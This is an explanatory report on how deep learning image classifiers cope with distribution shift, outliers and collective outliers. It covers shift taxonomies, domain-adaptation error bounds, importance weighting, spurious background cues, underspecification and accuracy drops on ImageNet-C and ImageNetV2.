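# Robustness of deep learning classifiers to distribution shift, outliers and collective outliers

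## What are distribution shift, outliers and collective outliers?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it later receives in use. An outlier is a single example that differs markedly from the rest of a dataset. Collective outliers are related examples that differ from the rest as a group, though each may look normal alone. Any of these can make a classifier give wrong answers, and in practice there are no sharp boundaries between them. For example, when a hospital replaces its scanners one at a time, the first images from the new scanners may be outliers. As more arrive, they form a group of collective outliers, and once all the scanners have been replaced, the distribution has shifted.

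### The classifier and its test set

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label y from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". In deep learning, f is a neural network with many layers, and its output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Supervised training uses a training set, a collection of inputs that people have already labelled correctly. The developers choose a loss, which measures how bad an answer is on one example, and a computer adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training set small. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It is "empirical" because the average is taken over the available examples.

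The easiest loss to read is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, average that loss over the joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of every pairing of an input with a label. The average is the risk, E[L(f(x), y)], and with this loss it equals the probability that the classifier gets a fresh example wrong. Accuracy is one minus that probability. (Networks usually train on a smoother loss, because a bare count of mistakes gives no hint of which way to nudge the parameters.)

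Developers can't compute the true risk because they don't know P(x, y), so they estimate it on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. The estimate is trustworthy if all training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution, or "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the condition as P_train(x, y) = P_test(x, y). When it holds, the average loss on the test set approaches the true risk as the test set grows. For example, a score of 95% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, but this applies only to images from that distribution. A test set split off at random from the same collection of photographs meets the condition almost automatically, while photographs that arrive a year later from another country may not.

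### Which part of the distribution changes

Distribution shift is any case where P_train(x, y) and P_test(x, y) differ. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that researchers used several names for roughly this idea, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", and proposed "dataset shift" as a single term.

The definition of distribution shift is very broad. MIT's lecture notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* give the extreme example of a classifier trained on handwritten Arabic numerals and tested on Roman ones, which no method could be expected to handle. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it specifies which shifts it covers.

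Researchers therefore sort shifts by splitting the joint distribution into factors, which probability theory allows in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how common each input is, P(y) is how common each class is, P(y | x) is how likely each class is for a given input, and P(x | y) is how common each input is within a given class.

**Covariate shift** changes P(x) but not P(y | x). ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) In an example from the MIT notes, a self-driving car learns on the sunny streets of San Francisco and then drives in snowy Boston. A pedestrian in snow is still a pedestrian, and the best possible answer for any given image is unchanged because it depends only on P(y | x). The car's classifier can still do worse, because it learned that relation well only for the kinds of image it had plenty of, or because ambiguous images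 have become more common. One of Moreno-Torres and colleagues' illustrations of covariate shift mistakenly shows the optimal boundary between two classes moving, which cannot happen while P(y | x) stays fixed.

**Label shift**, also known as prior probability shift, changes P(y) but not P(x | y). An example is a spam filter trained on mail that was half spam and then used in an office where 90% of the mail is spam, but each kind of mail looks the same as before. If the filter correctly classifies 95% of spam and 90% of legitimate mail, its accuracy is 92.5% on the balanced mail and 94.5% in the office. In an office with only 10% spam, it would be 90.5%. These differences come entirely from the proportion of spam, not from any change in the filter. The shift also changes how doubtful messages should be classified, because a message with even odds of being spam in the balanced mail has odds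 of nine to one in the first office.

**Concept shift** changes P(y | x), the relation between input and correct label, while P(x) stays the same. The MIT notes describe a shop that still uses a pre-pandemic model in March 2020 to recommend purchases from browsing habits. People who watched travel videos kept watching them, but they stopped buying plane tickets and might buy nature documentaries instead. Pure cases are hard to find, as the notes say, because the inputs usually drift too. A pure case also could not be detected from unlabelled inputs alone, since they only give information about P(x), which has not changed.

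**Subpopulation shift** changes the proportions of groups that were all present in training. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, describes the training data as a mixture of domains, P_train = Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution for one hospital, region, camera or user, and q_d is its share. The test data mix the same domains in different shares. An example is a speech recogniser trained on recordings that include a few Glaswegian voices and then used in Glasgow. If the groups are the classes, the shift is label shift. If the test domains were absent from training, *WILDS* calls the problem domain generalisation, but it acknowledges that the distinction is blurry when a domain is present in training but very rare.

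Moreno-Torres and colleagues attribute much distribution shift to two causes. The first is sample selection bias, in which the training data may have been collected unevenly. For example, researchers can survey students at their own university more easily than prisoners. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a handwriting dataset that excludes illegible characters, which removes more examples of some characters than others because some are more likely to be written illegibly. The second cause is change in the world after the data are collected. For example, a model that predicts electricity demand from past weather and usage becomes less accurate as the climate changes and renewable sources spread.

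### How well the categories hold up

A single change in the data can fit more than one category of distribution shift. Suppose a classifier reads printed digits that are all unambiguous, and a new batch contains more 7s than before. This is label shift, because the class frequencies have changed while each digit looks the same. It is also covariate shift, because the input frequencies have changed while the correct label for every image is the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this overlap by defining covariate shift to require that P(x | y) changes as well.

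A more serious problem is that several factors may change at once. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such cases aside because they considered them rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. It now looks doubtful that they are rarer, since *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classified four of eight tasks from the SALT dataset as combined covariate and concept shift. The evidence for concept shift is indirect, because the reported measures track inputs, label frequencies and accuracy, but not P(y | x) itself. Accuracy rose on six of the eight tasks, however, which fits the spam-filter arithmetic above, since test data with a larger share of common classes can make a model look better than it is. Theorists have started to model such combinations. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses a type of shift produced by a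 label shift and a covariate shift in succession.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, still sorts distribution shifts into the older categories of covariate, label and concept shift.

Strictly, "in-distribution" data come from the training distribution, and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) data come from a different one. People often apply these terms to single inputs, where their meaning is less clear. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) shows images at increasing levels of altered brightness. At one level, the classifier has lost about 13% of its accuracy but still classifies more than 80% of the images correctly. The paper finds no principled way to choose the level at which the images become OOD.

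Other authors avoid the problem by defining OOD in terms of classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that for most tasks an OOD input should mean one whose true label is not one of the classifier's classes, such as a fox shown to a network that classifies only cats and dogs. Tamang and colleagues classify this case as "concept shift", a term Moreno-Torres and colleagues use differently. Two papers that report results on "OOD data" may therefore have measured quite different things.

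Models trained on web-scale data pose a further difficulty because outsiders seldom know what was in the training set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such a model can look robust merely because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

### Global, contextual and collective outliers

Statisticians were already studying outliers in the nineteenth century. A division of outliers that suits this report is in *Data Mining*, a textbook that Jiawei Han and Micheline Kamber first published in 2000. The chapter *Outlier detection* in the 2023 edition defines an outlier as a data object that deviates so much from the others that a different mechanism might have produced it. This definition separates outliers from noise. For example, a bank customer's purchase of a bigger lunch than usual is noise, and a bank that called about every such purchase would lose customers. Purchases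 by a thief using the customer's card are outliers, because a different mechanism produced them.

A *global* outlier is unusual compared with the whole dataset, such as a card payment far larger than any the customer has made before. A *contextual* outlier is unusual only in its context. The textbook's example is a temperature of 28 °C in Toronto, which is normal in summer but an outlier in winter. In classification, a mislabelled example is similar, since a photograph of a cat and the label "dog" are each ordinary but wrong together.

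A *collective* outlier is a set of objects that deviates as a whole. The textbook's example is an electronics shop that ships thousands of orders a day. Some deliveries are always late, but a hundred late deliveries on a single day mean that something has broken, which inspecting any one order would not show. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, make the same three-way division but call the types point, contextual and collective anomalies. Their example of a collective anomaly is a heart trace that stays too long at a low value that is normal in itself.

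Chandola and colleagues add that collective anomalies can occur only where the data instances are related to one another, which matters for image classifiers. Heartbeats come in a sequence and orders have dates, but a folder of shuffled photographs has neither, so anyone looking for an odd group has to recover the relation, perhaps from visual similarity or from a record of which camera took which picture. The textbook chapter gives this as the reason why collective outliers are harder to find than the other types, since the searcher must discover the groups and judge them at the same time. Many detection methods also assume that normal data cluster and outliers are scattered, and a tight cluster of outliers in a diffuse dataset violates that assumption.

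"Collective outliers" has another meaning in machine learning that is easily confused with the textbook's. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, credit Han and Kamber with the term but apply it to clusters of training examples that models fail to learn, such as questions about a picture that require reading a sign in it. These examples are identified by how a model behaves during training, and each may be hard on its own, whereas the shop's late deliveries are odd only jointly. A stronger model might learn the questions, and they would then no longer be outliers in this sense. The hundred late deliveries would still be statistically unusual, whatever model was used.

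The term "collective outliers" has two meanings. For data arriving at a deployed system, the useful meaning is a group of inputs that are unusual together, even if each looks normal alone, because the aim is to detect whether something has changed. In the study of training sets, the term means a group of examples that the model fails to learn. A group can fit both definitions. For example, a faulty machine might produce a few hundred X-rays that each look normal alone but that the network never learns to classify correctly.

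### Outliers and shift in one formula

Outliers sound like a matter of single examples and shift like a matter of populations. A mixture connects them. Let P be the familiar distribution, R a distribution of unfamiliar data, and ε the share of inputs that come from R. The data in use then follow

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

Accuracy is an average over examples, so the accuracy on Q is the same weighted average of the accuracies on P and R. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on P and 30% on R, its accuracy on Q is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 30% = 93.7% when ε = 0.02. When ε = 0.30, it is 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 30% = 75.5%.

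Of 10,000 inputs, 9,800 are familiar and 200 are unfamiliar when ε = 0.02. The classifier makes 490 errors on the familiar inputs and 140 on the unfamiliar ones, so 2% of the inputs account for 22% of the errors. At ε = 0.30, it makes 350 errors on the 7,000 familiar inputs and 2,100 on the 3,000 unfamiliar ones.

Neither average reveals the 30%. The drop from 95% to 93.7% could be due to chance, because it is less than twice the standard error, which is between 0.7 and 0.8 points on a test set of 1,000 images. A score of 75.5% is alarming, but a classifier that had become somewhat worse at everything could get the same score. That problem would need a different remedy from a failure on R, and only a separate count for R can distinguish the two.

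The kind of data in R matters as much as its share, ε. If ε is small and R contains unrelated oddities, such as a thumb over the lens or an albino deer, the inputs from R are individual outliers. If ε is equally small but R contains related inputs, such as every picture from one misaligned camera, they form a group and can be collective outliers. A large ε means that the population has changed. If R already had a small share in the training data, a rise in ε is subpopulation shift. The formula is less useful for gradual change. When dusk dims every image a little, the data can't be sensibly split into old and new, so ε should be set to 1, with an R close to P.

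### Training, use and attack

In this simple picture, an outlier encountered during use spoils only its own prediction, whereas an outlier in the training set can alter the model's parameters and so affect its predictions on ordinary inputs. The MIT notes say that some models, including the basic support vector machine, are particularly sensitive to training outliers. They also warn against deleting these outliers without examining them. A reading from a damaged sensor is bad data, but an albino animal is a correct example of something rare, and a network trained without any is less likely to recognise one later.

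Outlier detection also differs between the two settings. When a training set is being cleaned, the outliers are already mixed in with the rest of the data. Once a classifier is trained, each new input can be compared with a data set that is ideally clean. This second task is OOD detection, which scores an input by how unlike the training data it appears, so that the system can reject it or refer it to a person. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) stresses that this is a separate problem from OOD generalisation, where the aim is to classify the unfamiliar input correctly.

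In an adversarial attack, an attacker searches for the small change to an image that does the most damage to a particular model's answer. Researchers therefore study the loss under the worst permitted change to each input, whereas for ordinary distribution shift they study the average loss over inputs chosen without regard to the model. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if it relies only on unmodified images, and synthetic if somebody has altered existing images to test robustness. They count adversarial examples as synthetic shifts. The changes can be tiny, and one of their settings allows each colour value in the image to move by at most 2 parts in 255. Software-made fog, blur and sensor noise are also synthetic shifts, but they are the same for every classifier, and researchers use them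 as stand-ins for bad weather and poor cameras.

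## Why does a classifier that does well on its own test set fail on other data?

A test score measures a classifier on one distribution, and the mathematics behind the score does not extend to others. Researchers have several explanations for the resulting failures, and the support for them differs. Theorems establish limits on what anyone can guarantee under distribution shift. The explanation of why classifiers rely on irrelevant cues, such as backgrounds, rests on proofs about linear classifiers and experiments on deep networks. The evidence that networks with the same test score can behave differently on new data comes mainly from experiments on real networks.

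### What a test score guarantees

Suppose a trained classifier has an error rate of ê on n fresh test examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ ê + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.01, the added margin is 1.5 percentage points. Like the standard error, this margin holds only for the distribution the test images were drawn from, however many there are. Guarantees based on training error have the same limit.

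A classifier's accuracy can be much lower on other data than on its own test set. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six kinds of network to label celebrity photographs as male or female. In one experiment, hair colour was correlated with gender in the training images, and the researchers changed that correlation in the new images. Average accuracy was 99.13% on the ordinary test set and 28.34% on the new images. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the networks were clearly relying on hair colour. In a milder experiment, the researchers trained the networks on people with black or blond hair and tested them on people with other hair colours. Accuracy fell from 97.85% to 87.81%.

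### A bound on error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out when low error on the training distribution, or source S, carries over to a new distribution, or target T. Their theorem covers classifiers with two possible labels. Let H be the set of classifiers that training could produce, such as all the parameter settings of one network. Then for every classifier h in H,

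ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target.

The divergence d(S, T), which they write d_HΔH, compares the two sets of inputs without using labels. Take any two classifiers in H and measure how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs in H:

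d(S, T) = 2 sup |Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|

The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions, so training on source data alone is unlikely to produce one that does well on the target. Concept shift can make λ large. Calculating λ requires labels from the target.

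Suppose, for example, that 95% of the training photographs (the source) show cows on grass or camels on sand, and the other 5% have the backgrounds swapped. In the new photographs (the target), half have the backgrounds swapped. One classifier in H goes by the animal's shape and is always right, and another goes by the background. They disagree on 5% of the source and 50% of the target. If no other pair in H has a larger gap, half the divergence is 0.45. Since the shape classifier is always right, λ = 0. The bound for the background classifier is 5% + 45% = 50%, which equals its target error. The bound for the shape classifier is 45%, although its target error is zero.

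To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is also wrong or h and h* disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus ½ d(S, T), and their rate of disagreement on the source is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

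### Why the bound is loose for deep networks

The divergence is hard to estimate from samples. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the theorem adds 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) to the bound, where v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With m = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this term is about 0.20 for v = 10 and 1.98 for v = 1,000. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless at v = 1,000, and deep networks have far larger VC dimensions.

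The other problem, which more data would not fix, is that the divergence depends on the worst pair of classifiers in H. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that a flexible set of classifiers can often separate source inputs from target inputs perfectly. Half the divergence is then 1, so the bound allows any target error. They also argue that users care about one trained classifier, not every pair in H, and that the true labels are not chosen to make that classifier fail.

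One method keeps the trained classifier fixed and trains a second one, the critic, to agree with it on source data and disagree with it on target data. The upper bound on target error is the source error plus the gap between the two disagreement rates, plus a small allowance for sampling. The bound relies on the assumption that this gap is at least as large as the classifier's true increase in error. On image benchmarks with ordinary training methods, the bound held in 98.9% of cases and was off by 15 points on average. Four competing estimators were off by 7 to 11 points, but they overestimated accuracy in 70% to 88% of cases.

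In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) reduced the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points in their own runs by no longer training the critic to disagree on target inputs that resemble the source, but the share of valid bounds fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. These results are encouraging, but the guarantee holds only if the assumption does, and Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling terms.

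Ben-David and colleagues' bound also inspired domain-adversarial learning, which trains a network's internal features to be useful for the task while hiding which distribution an input came from. This can lower the measured divergence without lowering the error. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that making the inputs look alike cannot create labels where the source has no information. Rosenfeld and Garg's method was also less reliable on networks trained this way, and its bound held in 75% of those cases.

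### What no algorithm can guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a cleverer algorithm cannot, in general, avoid these terms by using unlabelled target data, even under covariate shift, where each input keeps the same correct label.

One of their examples uses closely spaced points along a line. The odd-numbered points are the source, all labeled 0, and the even-numbered points are the target, all labeled 1. No point belongs to both distributions, so no point changes its label and covariate shift holds. The available classifiers divide the line at a single threshold, so they can hardly distinguish the odd points from the even ones, and the divergence is tiny. Yet the best classifier for the source gets nearly every target point wrong.

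Suppose the even points might all be 0 or might all be 1. An algorithm trained on labelled odd points and unlabelled even points gets the same data in both cases. Whatever classifier it returns, the error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. The paper uses this to prove that covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough. For any algorithm and sample size, there is a task that meets both conditions and on which the algorithm has at least an even chance of an error rate of 50% or worse. A similar construction shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either.

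These theorems describe the worst case, and adaptation often works. But they show that its success depends on some further fact about the task, which unlabelled data can't confirm. Covariate shift is a particularly weak assumption for photographs. The same image almost never occurs in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with the assumption.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift there is a classical correction. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in training, q(x) its probability in use, and ℓ(x) the classifier's average loss on x. Then

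E_q[ℓ(x)] = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · ℓ(x) = E_p[(q(x)/p(x)) · ℓ(x)]

Multiplying each training loss by q(x)/p(x) makes the average over the training data an unbiased estimate of the loss in use. For label shift, the weight is q(y)/p(y). In the animal example, each photograph with a swapped background gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and each of the others gets 0.50/0.95 ≈ 0.53.

The derivation requires p(x) to be above zero wherever q(x) is, and in practice p(x) must not be close to zero there either. Suppose swapped backgrounds make up only 0.01% of the training distribution but still half of the new one. Their weight is now 5,000, and a training set of 10,000 photographs contains one of them on average. A classifier that classifies by background has a true error of 50% on the new data. The table shows the error that importance weighting would estimate for it.

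| Swapped photographs in the training set | Chance of this happening | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 18% | 100% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 150% or more |

The estimates average 50%, as they should in theory, but most are badly wrong and some are impossible. If p(x) is exactly zero, there are no photographs of that kind to weight.

Weighting can also do harm when the labels have changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives a pair of examples in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier must output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. In one version, the training labels are 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else, and all the target inputs lie above 0.9. Ordinary training picks a threshold of 0.7, so it outputs 0 for every target input. Weighted training concentrates on the region above 0.9, where the training labels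 are 1, so it outputs 1 for every target input. If the target labels are all 1, weighted training classifies every target input correctly and ordinary training gets them all wrong. If the target labels are all 0, the results are reversed, even though the unlabelled data are the same.

Deep networks bring a further problem. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the networks early on, but for most ratios the effect had vanished after enough passes through the training data. Differently weighted networks agreed with one another about as much as networks that differed only in their random starting point. (The comparison is slightly generous, because the researchers first combined nine networks for each weight.)

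The likely reason is that a deep network can classify every training example correctly, so fitting one example doesn't require misclassifying another. Once it does, further training lowers the loss by making the network's scores more extreme. With an exponential loss, multiplying an example's loss by 256 has the same effect as subtracting ln 256 ≈ 5.5 from its score, which matters when scores are small but becomes negligible as they grow. For linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate, theorists had already proved that training converges to the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples, whatever the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of Byrd and Lipton's finding.

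However, a penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect of weighting, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Removing all examples of one class also changed the predictions. The effect of weighting can also take a long time to fade. A language model that people usually fine-tune for 3 or 4 passes through the data needed over 100 before its behaviour settled under the more extreme weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also treats weighting as able to influence training that stops after a finite number of steps.

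### Cows on grass and camels on sand

A classifier might use the background because the animal is hard to make out, but it can also do so when shape alone gives the right answer every time, which is harder to explain. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this second case using deliberately easy tasks in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They found two causes, which they call geometric and statistical skew. Their proofs are for linear classifiers.

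Suppose a classifier gives the correct answer a score of

w_s · s + w_b · b

where s is how clearly the shape indicates the right animal, and b is +1 on the usual background and −1 on a swapped one. A negative score means a wrong answer. The maximum-margin classifier gives every training example a score of at least 1 while keeping √(w_s² + w_b²), the length of its weights, as small as possible. If s = 1 for every animal, the solution is w_s = 1 and w_b = 0. The classifier ignores the background, however rare the swapped photographs are.

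**Geometric skew** appears when some animals are harder to recognise than others. Suppose a few cows are half hidden and have s = 0.2. Thousands of cows on grass will probably include some of these, but a handful of cows on sand may include none. A classifier that used only shape would need w_s = 5 to give the hidden cows a score of 1. One that also uses the background can meet every requirement with w_s = 1.67 and w_b = 0.67, which reduces the length of the weight vector from 5 to 1.8. The maximum-margin classifier therefore uses the background. A half-hidden cow on sand then scores 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier labels it a camel.

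Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version. Let r be the length needed to fit the swapped examples by shape alone, divided by the length needed to fit all the examples by shape alone. Then

1 − 2√r ≤ w_b ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example, r = 1/5, so w_b must lie between 0.11 and 4. As the swapped examples become rarer, r falls towards 0 and w_b must rise towards 1. The researchers also observed in two standard image datasets that larger datasets need longer weights, which the theorem does not explain. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more difficult examples.

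**Statistical skew** comes from stopping training after a finite time. Return to the case where s = 1 for every training animal, so that the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background. Let p be the share of usual backgrounds. At the start of training, every example pushes w_s up, while the usual and swapped backgrounds push w_b in opposite directions. The net push on w_b is 2p − 1 times the push on w_s, or 0.9 times when p = 0.95. Later training has to undo this, but by then the losses and the corrections are tiny. For continuous training from zero with an exponential loss, the equations have an exact solution:

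w_s = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]
w_b = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

With p = 0.95, the ratio w_b/w_s is 0.24 at time t = 1,000 and still 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. The classifier mislabels a new half-hidden cow on sand, with s = 0.2, at the earlier time but labels it correctly at the later time. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t across their easy tasks, and more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger.

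Importance weighting can remove the statistical skew by balancing the usual and swapped photographs, but it can't remove the geometric skew, because the maximum-margin boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

To look for statistical skew in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced image set and then duplicated the examples with the usual cue until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates leave the geometry unchanged, yet networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the cue. In another test, they added a line to each image whose colour was linked to the class only during training. A deep network lost at least 10 points of accuracy when that link changed, and they attributed the loss to geometric skew. The same conflict between object and background appears in the Waterbirds images of birds on land and water. The researchers do not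 claim that their two mechanisms explain every failure of deep networks, and they describe several others.

### Equal scores, different classifiers

If every training and test photograph showed a cow on grass or a camel on sand, a classifier that used shape and one that used background would both score 100% on the test set, and the data would give no basis for choosing between them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many classifiers that do equally well on in-distribution data. Incidental choices, such as the random initial parameters, then determine which one it returns.

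They illustrate the idea with a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Values of β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and less than 5% with the second.

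D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified neural network mathematically. They showed that a small shift in the inputs, designed to make one trained network fail, could triple that network's error while barely affecting another network with the same in-distribution error.

In their experiments on real networks, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Two copies gave different answers for 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects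 in varied settings, compared with 25% of ordinary test images from the same classes.

Pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, and every copy's accuracy fell by a large amount. Underspecification explains why some copies lost a few points more than others, but not why they all did so badly. It is also consistent with accuracy on the line, the finding that more accurate models tend to do better on shifted data too, because that pattern appears across models whose ordinary accuracy varies much more widely than the copies' does.

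These differences can still matter in practice. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random initialisation, and tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. The copies' performance varied more on these images than on the ordinary test set. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

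## How much accuracy is lost when test images are corrupted or newly collected?

ImageNet-era classifiers typically lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on new photographs collected to match the original test images, and far more on corrupted or deliberately difficult images. Some of that loss came from how researchers had chosen and labelled the images. Models trained on web-scale data do better on the same tests, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from similar images in their training data. The newest models still fail on some changes that people barely notice.

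### Corrupted images: ImageNet-C

The pixelated images on which D'Amour and colleagues' networks lost 56 points came from a dataset called ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this dataset, which applies 15 software-generated corruptions to the validation images normally used to test ImageNet classifiers. There are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every image has 75 corrupted copies. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these corruptions because they wanted to test networks on kinds of damage that were absent from the training data.

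Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of the error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE_c = Σ E_network(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values of CE_c, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

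Suppose a new network's error rates at five severities of fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The corruption error is the ratio of the sums, 250/350, or 71%. This may be below 100% because the new network is more accurate in general rather than more resistant to fog. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean images from each of its error rates in fog. If the clean errors are 20% and 40%, the result is (250 − 100)/(350 − 200) = 100%, because fog raises both networks' error rates by the same number of points.

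Something close to this happened in practice. These are some of Hendrycks and Dietterich's results:

| Network | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the error on clean images fell by 45%, but the mean corruption error fell by only 23%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better networks had brought almost no improvement in relative robustness. The mean combines very different results. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet on images with altered brightness, but 89% as many on images blurred as if by frosted glass. The mean also weights all 15 corruptions equally, so it can't predict accuracy for a particular camera, which may often be used in fog but never behind frosted glass.

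### New photographs: ImageNetV2

ImageNet-C is a synthetic shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) instead tried to avoid any shift by repeating the steps that had created ImageNet's validation set. They wanted to see whether classifiers would score the same on the new images.

To build ImageNetV2, researchers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded at around the same time as the original ImageNet validation images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then picked out the images that showed a given class from grids of 48. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some of the original validation images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for those too. For each class, they drew ten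 new images whose selection frequencies matched the originals', and they removed wrongly labelled images by hand. The resulting dataset has 10,000 images.

Every classifier did worse on newly collected ImageNet test images, by 11 to 14 points in most cases. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance can't explain these drops, since the sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point. Accuracy also fell by 3 to 15 points on a new test set for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes.

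An obvious suspect was overfitting to the test set. Researchers had spent almost a decade adjusting their networks to score well on the same validation images, and some of that progress might not carry over to others. If so, the newest networks should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the older ones. Across the ImageNet classifiers, the new accuracy was roughly

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

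so a network that scored 70% on the old images would score 57.5% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would score 68.6%. The ranking of the networks hardly changed either. Recht and colleagues could not exclude a form of overfitting that costs every network the same amount, but they thought a difference between the two sets of images was the likelier cause.

They had good evidence that small differences in image selection matter. It came from two further test sets, which they built by choosing easier images from the same pool of Flickr pictures.

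| How the researchers chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency available | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

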